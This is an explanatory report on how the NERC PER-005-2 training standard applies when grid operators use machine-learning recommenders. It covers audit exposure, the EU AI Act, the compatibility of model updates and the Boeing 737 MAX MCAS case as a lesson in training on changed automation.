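NERC writes the standards, and the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. FERC's *Order Approving Reliability Standard* approved PER-005-2 in June 2014, and the standard took effect in the United States in July 2016, after a two-year lead time. *The Real Challenge with PER-005 Compliance*, a guide from the training company HSI, still treats it as binding after ten years. Canadian provinces adopt their own editions. Alberta has used one since December 2019, according to AESO's *Alberta Reliability Standard Audit Worksheet*, and the revised edition in AESO's *Operations Personnel Training* takes effect in July 2029.

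Reliability coordinators, transmission operators and balancing authorities have the main duties under PER-005-2. Companies that own transmission lines have nearly the same duties if staff in their local control rooms can act independently. Some generator dispatch centres have lighter duties.

### Adding a recommender to the standard's own example

The guidance accompanying NERC's standard, *Operations Personnel Training*, includes a sample task in which an operator faces a System Operating Limit violation, such as a line carrying more power than its limit allows. The operator must carry out "the correct procedure for the circumstances" and bring the loading back within normal limits.

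Suppose a utility already has this task on its list and then installs a machine-learning tool that recommends which power plants should change their output to relieve the line.

| Part | What the company must do | With the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| R1.1 | List its real-time reliability-related tasks, using a documented method | The overload task is already listed, and the company decides whether using the tool is a separate task |
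| 1.1.1 | Review the list every calendar year and update it if necessary | The next review should ask whether the tool has changed the task |
| 1.2 | Develop training materials based on the list | The materials must cover relieving overloads, but the text does not say that they must cover the tool |
| 1.3 | Deliver the training | Operators receive whatever the company's programme contains |
| 1.4 | Evaluate the programme every calendar year and make the changes identified | If the evaluation finds that operators need practice with wrong advice, the company must add it |
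| R3 | Verify at least once that each operator can perform each assigned task | An operator who passed before the tool arrived needs no second check unless the task has changed |
| 3.1 | Verify this within six months for a new or modified task | If the tool has changed the task, the company must check every operator assigned to it |
| R4 | Use simulation in emergency training, if the company meets certain criteria | The simulator must behave like the grid, but need not include the tool |
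| R5 | Train certain support staff on how their jobs affect the listed tasks | Staff who plan outages may need to learn how their data reach the tool |

Much depends on whether the tool has "modified" the task. Because R3 requires only one successful check, an operator who passed in 2017 could use the new recommender for years without another. (US nuclear operators, by contrast, take an operating test every year.)

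The answer may depend on how the company words its task list. One utility might list "relieve an overloaded line", which still applies after the tool is installed. Another might list each method separately and add "relieve an overloaded line using the recommender". The second utility has clearly created a new task and has six months to check its operators. The first can argue that nothing has changed, although it installed the same software. A company with a more detailed list therefore takes on more duties.

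Even a check under R3 may not show whether an operator can catch bad advice. The sample task's measurable standard is loading within normal limits. If the tool gives correct advice during the check, an operator who accepts it without thinking will meet that standard.

#### What the simulator has to include

R4 applies to companies that control equipment with an Interconnection Reliability Operating Limit, a limit whose violation could lead to cascading outages. It also applies to companies that have protection systems or operating guides for dealing with such violations.

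These companies must use technology that reproduces the grid's behaviour, but they do not need a copy of their own network. FERC settled this for the standard's predecessor, PER-005-1, in Order No. 742 (Federal Register, 2010). Most utilities and trade bodies that commented had argued that operators mainly need to understand how a grid responds, which a generic simulator can teach. That argument is weaker for a recommender, because a generic simulator can show operators how voltage falls when a line trips but cannot show them when a particular tool gives bad advice.

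PER-005-1 also required at least 32 hours of emergency training a year. PER-005-2 has no minimum, because NERC decided that each company should set the amount based on its own analysis.

#### The staff who maintain the tool

R5 covers staff who coordinate outages, assess the grid for the current or next day, or calculate operating limits. If one of them enters a line outage late, the recommender may give advice as if the line were still in service. A company could reasonably include this in the staff's training, since R5 is about how their work affects the operator's tasks.

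PER-005-2 probably does not cover the engineers who keep the recommender running. In Order No. 693 of 2007, FERC noted that staff who maintain the state estimator, contingency analysis and alarm software can affect reliability, and told NERC to consider requiring training for them. NERC's *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation for Approval* (2014) explains why it decided against this. A NERC subcommittee searched 208 grid events whose causes analysts had classified. It found that human error or lack of training may have been a factor in 44 and, on closer examination, contributed to ten. Six of those ten involved the loss of control room software, and the subcommittee attributed only two of the six to a lack of training.

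Two events in 208 is a small share, but the database contained only reportable events from October 2010 to May 2013. It would not show how often badly maintained software misled an operator without causing a reportable event. FERC accepted the exclusion in its 2014 order but told NERC to reconsider it if later events suggested the training was needed. So PER-005-2 still does not require training for staff like those who restarted FirstEnergy's alarm server in 2003.

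### The argument that the duty already exists

According to the guidance attached to the standard, any systematic approach to training will determine the skills and knowledge needed for each task. An operator who uses a recommender to relieve an overload needs to know when not to follow it. On this reading, a company that never asks what its operators need to know about the tool has not used the systematic approach that R1 requires.

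NERC took a similar view of R1 in its petition asking FERC to approve the standard. It wrote that R1 requires companies to analyse the skills and knowledge their operators need to perform the listed tasks competently. NERC used this to explain why the 32-hour minimum was unnecessary, and that explanation would fail if companies could skip the analysis.

#### What the Department of Energy's method would find

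The guidance refers companies to three US Department of Energy handbooks, *A Systematic Approach to Training* (1994), *Alternative Systematic Approaches to Training* (1995) and *Table-Top Needs Analysis* (1996). The department wrote its training handbooks mainly for its nuclear facilities. Their method breaks a job into tasks, and examines the conditions in which people perform each task and the tools they use. Applied to the overload task, it might produce this:

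| Step | Tool or source | Condition that makes it harder | What the operator has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the overload | Meters at both ends of the line | One meter is faulty | Which other readings should agree |
| Find a remedy | Recommender | Its network model still includes a line that is out of service | How to compare the model with the outage list |
| Decide whether to use it | Recommender and an engineering study | Several lines have tripped in a storm | In which conditions the tool has performed badly |
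| Relieve the line | Telephone or remote control | The line's flow rises after the change | How to stop and find another remedy unaided |

An analyst who fills in the third column honestly will almost certainly include tool failures. The analyst would still have to choose which failures to teach, and might reasonably spend more time on an out-of-date network model than on a fault that the software reports.

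Baltimore Gas and Electric asked FERC to make the department's method compulsory. FERC refused in Order 742, although it called the method "a particularly good and relevant model". A company can therefore use another method, but on this argument any sound method would lead the company to ask how the tool can mislead an operator.

#### Duties that FERC found in the word "systematic"

Order 742 also shows that FERC will enforce duties that the standard does not spell out. PER-005-1 did not explicitly require that reliability coordinators' staff understand the area they oversee, that operators receive continuing training, or that instructors be competent. Some companies objected that auditors could not enforce requirements missing from the text. FERC held that the standard covered all three, and described the last two as part of any systematic approach to training. It added that continuing training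 must cover new tasks, and that a training plan should close the gap between the skills a task requires and those an operator has.

These rulings concerned the old standard, but NERC told FERC that the substance of R1 was unchanged in PER-005-2. An operator who cannot recognise bad advice has the kind of gap FERC described.

### The argument that it does not

PER-005-2 lists no subjects that every course must cover. NERC's explanatory notes say that R4 does not even require training on the interconnection limits that determine which companies it applies to. If companies can decide whether to teach those limits, the standard probably does not require them to teach the weaknesses of one tool.

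PER-005-2 has no sentence requiring training on advisory software, although NERC does name specific training topics in another standard. The draft audit worksheet from NERC (2016) for PER-006-1, which covers training for generator operators, quotes a requirement to train certain staff on how protection systems and remedial action schemes work. NERC's white paper on machine learning is only advice, so it cannot add a similar requirement for advisory software.

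Order 742 is also a limited precedent for finding a duty to train on tool failures in PER-005-2. Older training standards had stated all three of the duties that FERC found in PER-005-1, and FERC was considering whether the new wording kept them. No earlier standard had required training on tool failures, so there was no such duty to carry over. The order also states that each company determines its specific training from the tasks its operators perform.

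The standard also lets companies write their own task lists. NERC's *System Personnel Training* (2009), the text of PER-005-1, required a yearly update "to identify new or modified tasks for inclusion in training". PER-005-2 requires a review, and an update only if necessary. NERC described its changes to R1 as non-substantive clarifications, so the old purpose presumably still applies. But a company could review its list, decide that "relieve an overloaded line" still describes the work, and leave the list unchanged, recording only the date of the review.

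FERC's estimate of the paperwork is weak evidence that it expected little analysis. FERC assumed that a transmission owner new to the standard would need 15 hours, at a cost of $894.30, to develop a training programme, materials and a task list. The figure is an average for a federal paperwork review and includes owners with no staff to train, so it does not limit the work an owner must do. Still, 15 hours is too little time to study how a machine-learning tool fails as well as everything else on the list.

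The arguments against a specific duty to teach tool failures are stronger, because the standard regulates how a company develops its training and leaves the content to the company. The arguments in favour do show that the company must analyse what the task requires, and that an analysis ignoring a tool operators use every day would be hard to defend.

### What an auditor could cite

While the standard was still in draft, NERC's compliance staff warned that without a definition of a "systematic" approach, auditors would find it difficult to assess how a company develops its training. NERC's *Draft Reliability Standard Compliance Guidance for PER-005-2* (2013) gave auditors a more specific question, whether the company had determined the skills and knowledge its operators need for their tasks.

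NERC's *Draft Reliability Standard Audit Worksheet* (January 2014) tells auditors to compare the task list with the company's method, read a sample of the training materials, match selected operators to attendance logs, and look for evidence of the yearly evaluation. Auditors do not require a particular training model, but they check that the company assessed its training needs, conducted the training and evaluated it. They may leave R1 out of the audit if they see little risk to the grid.

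The worksheet is also relevant to whether a recommender modifies a task. It says that rewording a task for clarity does not modify the task if "the task performance or knowledge requirements" stay the same. An auditor could argue from this that a tool that adds to what the operator must know does modify the task, even if the wording is unchanged. That reading is sensible, but the worksheet does not state it. The worksheet is also a draft, and it tells auditors to rely on the standard where the two differ.

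The standard grades violations by severity, and none of its descriptions mentions a course that covers a task but omits a tool. An auditor would have to fit the omission into one of the existing descriptions:

| What the auditor finds | What the auditor could cite | Likely severity |
|---|---|---|
| The company never worked out what skills and knowledge the overload task requires | No systematic approach (R1) | High |
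| The company's programme includes exercises on wrong advice, but it never ran them | Training not delivered according to the programme (1.3) | Possibly severe |
| The yearly evaluation found that operators needed practice with wrong advice, and the company changed nothing | Identified changes not made (1.4) | Moderate |
| The company listed use of the recommender as a new task but did not check its operators within six months | Capabilities not verified in time (3.1) | High |
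| The company analysed the overload task and trained operators in it, but never considered that the tool might be wrong | Probably nothing | None |

The first and last cases can be hard to tell apart. An auditor can easily fault a company with no analysis, but would need to judge the quality of the work if a company's analysis lists "knowledge of the recommender" and its training covers only which buttons to press, because that company has been systematic, though badly. Attendance logs won't help much. The standard requires them to show only who attended, what the training was called and when it took place, so a session called "Relieving overloaded lines" could have included several wrong recommendations or none.

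In the middle three cases, the auditor relies on what the company has written about itself. This gives companies a reason not to test their operators with wrong advice, because a test may reveal a problem that they then have to fix under 1.4. PJM made a related complaint before FERC approved the standard, arguing that accrediting whole training programmes would work better than examining individual records and course materials. FERC replied that companies could use accreditation if they also met every requirement of PER-005-2.

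There is no known published penalty for leaving tool failures out of a course, so it is uncertain how NERC or FERC would decide a disputed case. A dispute would most likely follow an event in which an operator acted on a tool's bad advice. Investigators would then read the company's task analysis far more closely than a routine auditor does, and might conclude that it should have covered the tool.

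### How the EU AI Act differs

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations, detect malfunctions and override their output. It also explicitly requires that these people be able to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

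These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. The new dates are December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first is for uses that the act itself lists as high-risk, including safety components in electricity supply. The second is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

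A European grid company would first have to establish whether its recommender is a safety component. A tool that recommends ways to prevent a line from overheating has a good claim to be one, while a tool that forecasts electricity prices does not. The supplier of an advisory tool might argue that it only prepares a decision for the operator, but that argument is weak if operators usually follow its recommendations.

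| Question | PER-005-2 | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty? | A task on the company's list | Use of the AI system |
| Does the text name automation bias? | No | Yes, in Article 14 |
| Must the people using the tool have training? | Yes, in their listed tasks | Yes, enough to oversee the system |
| Does the text require practice with a failing tool? | No | No |

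The biggest difference is what triggers the duty. Under the AI Act, the system itself triggers it, so a company cannot avoid it by keeping the wording of a task unchanged. An inspector could ask what training qualifies an operator to oversee the recommender, and "the operator knows how to relieve an overload" would not be a full answer.

The act is less specific about what that training should contain. A company might try to comply with a short briefing that defines automation bias and tells operators to watch for it. The Berlin experiments suggest that a warning alone is not enough.

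### Putting tool failures on the task list

A North American utility can create a clearer duty for itself by rewriting the sample task:

*Given an overloaded line and a recommendation that may be wrong, decide whether to follow the recommendation, and bring the line within its limit.*

The rest of the standard then applies to the reworded task. The utility has to develop training materials for it, deliver the training and evaluate the training every year. Within six months, it also has to verify that each operator assigned to the task can perform it, and a check that uses only correct advice would not show this.

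If a utility has 40 operators and each check takes 45 minutes, an instructor needs only 30 hours to check them all. The legal exposure may worry the utility more. For tasks already on the list, a company that has checked 38 of its 40 operators commits only a moderate violation. For a new or modified task, the standard doesn't scale the severity to the number of operators missed, and missing the six-month deadline for even two could count as a high violation.

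A compliance manager might therefore prefer to leave the task as it is and add wrong recommendations to the existing overload exercises. Operators would get the same practice without the six-month deadline. But the exercises would be easier to drop when simulator time runs short, because nothing on the task list would show that they were missing.

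## Keeping training current when a tool is retrained or updated

The wrong recommendations in a utility's overload exercises come from one version of the tool. When the vendor retrains the tool on newer data, it can start making errors under different conditions. Operators may then check advice that has become reliable and accept advice that no longer is. As a result, the operator and the tool together can perform worse after an update, even though the tool alone has improved.

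### How a better tool can lead to worse decisions

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a doctor whose software predicts which patients will return to hospital. The software is 95 per cent accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 per cent accurate but errs on elderly patients. She doesn't know this and keeps trusting it on them.

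They measure the problem with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

Suppose a utility runs two versions of a diagnostic tool on the same 1,000 past cases. The old version is right on 900, the new one on 940, and both are right on 860. Compatibility is 860/900, or 95.6 per cent. The new version corrects 80 of the old one's 100 errors, but 40 of its own 60 errors are new to operators.

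A score of 95.6 per cent is only slightly higher than it would be if the two versions' errors were unrelated. The new version is right on 94 per cent of all cases, so it would then be right on about 94 per cent of the cases the old version got right. The score therefore means little unless it is compared with the new version's accuracy.

Where the new errors occur also matters. Suppose operators have learned to check the tool's diagnoses during storms and accept all others, and that a check catches 80 per cent of errors.

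| Conditions | Cases | Old version's errors | New version's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storms | 150 | 90 | 20 |
| Hot afternoons | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| Everything else | 750 | 10 | 0 |

Operators miss 28 of the old version's errors, 18 in storms and 10 elsewhere. If they keep the same habits with the new version, they miss 44, including all 40 on hot afternoons. If they learn to check on hot afternoons too, they miss only 12. Forty new errors in storms would have done much less harm, because operators were already checking there. Bansal and colleagues therefore define a stricter test, local compatibility, which an update passes only if it adds no errors in the cases where the user trusts the tool.

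### Experiments on updates

Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with Marvin, the simulated assistant from the assembly-line game described earlier. Workers played 150 rounds, and halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80 to 85 per cent. When the update added no new errors, the workers' results improved. When it added new errors, the workers did worse than those whose Marvin had stayed at 80 per cent. Their results later levelled off as they learned the new pattern of errors, so part of the harm came from having to relearn. The experiment did not test whether a briefing would have shortened the relearning. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) presents the same research, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

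The researchers also trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The later models were better in every case, but their compatibility with the earlier ones was only 40 to 76 per cent. A vendor's routine update would rarely involve 25 times as much data, so a grid tool would probably change less.

Operators may not notice that a tool has changed unless someone tells them. In an online experiment reported in *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025), 252 people searched for matches to old portraits with one of two face-recognition models, picked at random for each search. Asked whether the model had changed since the previous search, participants were right 49 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. They found 63 per cent of the available matches with the better model and 56 per cent with the other, but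 were no more accurate about the matches they chose. These figures understate the better model's advantage because they count only matches that the model had placed in the results. The portraits usually changed from one search to the next, which made a change of model hard to spot. An operator who uses one tool every day might do better.

Telling people that a model is new without telling them how it differs can also lead them to guess wrongly. Ten regular users of a photo-identification site kept diaries for two weeks while they compared the same two models, knowing only that one was new. They came up with conflicting theories, and some thought the old model was slower, although both took the same time.

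*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse, and other research in which a simple notice of an update helped restore trust after failures. Telling operators that the tool "has been improved" could therefore restore their trust even if the new version does not warrant it. A useful notice gives the error rates in the conditions that changed.

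### Changed automation on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is the best-documented case of a manufacturer changing automation without training its users on the change. Its software controlled the aircraft instead of advising the pilots, and it did not learn from data, but the case is still relevant because of how the manufacturer and the regulator decided what pilots needed to know.

The MAX had heavier engines than earlier 737s, in a different position, which could push the nose too high in some circumstances. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could lower the nose without a command from the pilots. Good Morning America reported that false data from a faulty sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The pilots' manual did not mention MCAS. According to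 a passage of the congressional report quoted by AirInsight, Boeing had asked to remove mention of it, and the FAA had agreed, hours after approval of a redesign of the system.

#### How the training level was set

Pilots moving from the 737 NG to its successor, the 737 MAX, needed training only on the differences. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that one of Boeing's design objectives was to keep this training at Level B, which involves no simulator. In 2011, Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots could not fly both models interchangeably. In July 2014, Boeing announced that the MAX would need no simulator training, more than two years before the FAA decided. In 2015, the FAA believed that several systems, though not MCAS, would require simulator training,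 but it eventually approved a computer-based course that it estimated would take about two hours.

This reversed the systematic approach to training, because Boeing started from the training it wanted. The committee found that this even limited the safety features Boeing put on the aircraft. CBS News reported that Boeing also assumed pilots would respond to an MCAS failure in about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator in 2012.

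The MAX was also supposed to alert pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. These sensors measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The alert did not work on most of the fleet because it depended on an optional display. Boeing employees knew this, but the airlines and pilots did not. The day before the first crash, a crew on the same aircraft faced the same fault without the alert. They recovered after an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told them to cut power to the motor that was pushing the nose down. Like FirstEnergy's operators, the crew had no way of knowing that they could not rely on the absence of an alert.

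The committee's majority staff wrote the report, which also blames the design, Boeing's management and the FAA's oversight. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had followed the rules. The crashes show the danger of classifying a change as minor to avoid the cost of simulator training, although they do not prove that such training would have prevented them.

#### What changed after the crashes

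The FAA's first training proposal after the 737 MAX crashes still didn't include simulator training. The draft, based on a March 2019 evaluation, required classroom training on what MCAS does, how it fails and which alerts accompany a failure, according to AVweb. Boeing didn't agree to support simulator training until January 2020, according to Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*. A new draft in October 2020 required every pilot to see MCAS activate in a full-flight simulator, according to AIN (2020).

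Boeing also redesigned MCAS, and the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) found the changes safe for a return to service, subject to conditions. The FAA added topics to MAX pilots' recurrent training and extended some of their simulator training to 737 NG pilots, because the two models have similar warning and trim systems. A utility that finds a gap in its training on a new version should likewise check whether operators of related tools have the same gap.

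### Classifying an update

Before installing an update, analysts can run the old and new versions on the same validation cases and compare their errors under each condition. An update's class depends on whether operators have to change what they check. In the running example, checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above 2.5 per cent.

| Class | What the comparison shows | What the utility does |
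|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Error rates are about the same in every condition | Logs the new version and tells operators |
| Small | Error rates have changed, but no condition now needs checking that did not before | Briefs operators before their first shift with it |
| Large | A condition that operators used to accept now needs checking, or the tool has a new function or mode | Retrains and retests operators before they use it |

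The invented update is large because the error rate on hot afternoons has risen from zero to 40 per cent, although overall accuracy has improved. If only the storm figures had changed, a briefing would be enough, because the new error rate of 13 per cent still justifies checking. A briefing is also enough when advisories become safe to accept in a given condition, since an operator who misses the change loses time on needless checks but does not follow bad advice.

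Testing an update on a small sample can miss a large change in the tool's performance. By the 3/n rule, a version that gets all 50 of its storm cases right could still be wrong in 6 per cent of storms. The vendor may also have retrained the tool on last year's storms, so the utility should keep some test cases that the vendor never sees. The utility should also classify the update before anyone promises an installation date, and give that decision to someone whose budget does not pay for the simulator time.

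For a large update, the cases on which the two versions differ, here 80 corrected errors and 40 new ones, make a good sorting exercise. The retest should mix storm cases with hot-afternoon cases that include both right and wrong advice, without telling operators which condition is being tested. Otherwise they could pass by checking everything.

### Matching the simulator to the control room

Operators who practise on one version of the tool and work with another learn to expect errors in the wrong situations. The simulator should therefore run the same version as the control room, except while operators are preparing for a large update. If a utility has 40 operators and can retrain eight a week, the first group will go back to the old version for at least four weeks before everyone is ready to switch. The simulator and the control room tool should both display the version number, and each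 operator needs a reminder of the differences on the day of the switch.

Waiting until the last group has trained is usually better than installing the update early. In the example, operators using the old version miss 28 errors per 1,000 cases, while operators using the new version without training miss 44. If the old version has a fault that needs fixing immediately, the utility could install the new one and hide its diagnoses on hot afternoons until training is finished. Going back to an earlier version also counts as an update, because some operators may have trained only on the later one.

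The utility should record the version that produced each advisory and the version each operator last trained on. A supervisor can then see who is about to start a shift on an unfamiliar version, and an investigator can reconstruct what an operator had learned. NERC requires companies to keep evidence of compliance with PER-005-2 for three years or the time since their last audit, whichever is longer. The same period would be a sensible minimum for version records.

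### Updates that come faster than the deadlines

A vendor that retrains its tool every month could release 12 versions between the yearly task-list reviews that PER-005-2 requires. If one version modified a task, operators could meet the standard's six-month deadline by passing a check on that version, even though the control room had since installed five newer ones. The standard allows a utility to act sooner, and utilities should do so for large updates.

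Frequent small updates can also add up to a large change. If each of six monthly updates is 99 per cent compatible with the version before it, and no lost case is recovered, the sixth is only about 94 per cent compatible with the version operators trained on (0.99⁶ ≈ 0.94). Analysts should therefore compare each new version with the one operators last trained on, as well as with the previous month's.

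The vendor can reduce the amount of retraining. Software trains a model by minimising a loss, a number that measures how bad its errors are. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × penalty for new errors

A larger λ gives a more compatible but usually less accurate model. In the paper's tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but further gains reduced accuracy more. A utility could ask for compatible updates in its contract, along with fewer releases and advance notice of each. It should not insist on perfect compatibility, because a much more accurate version may be worth a day of operator retraining.

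### Tools that learn continuously

Some machine-learning tools can adjust after every new case. This makes NERC's advice to cover changes in reliability hard to follow, because an instructor cannot prepare an exercise on errors that may have changed by the next shift. Marvin's workers had 75 rounds to adapt to a single update, but operators of a tool that changes every night might never have enough time to adapt.

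The simplest solution is to let a copy of the tool learn in the background and release its changes as numbered versions, which the utility can classify like any other update. But the version in the control room will lag behind changes in the grid. If a large solar farm opens between releases, the tool's forecasts may get worse even though the software hasn't changed, so analysts still have to track its errors in service.

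If the vendor cannot keep the tool from learning during live use, the utility could save a copy of the tool each night and test it on a fixed set of cases. If the error rate in a condition rose above the break-even point, the software would hide the advice for that condition until operators had trained on the change. This protects operators only in conditions that the test cases cover. In any other condition, the tool is outside its operating envelope, even if it performed well the day before.
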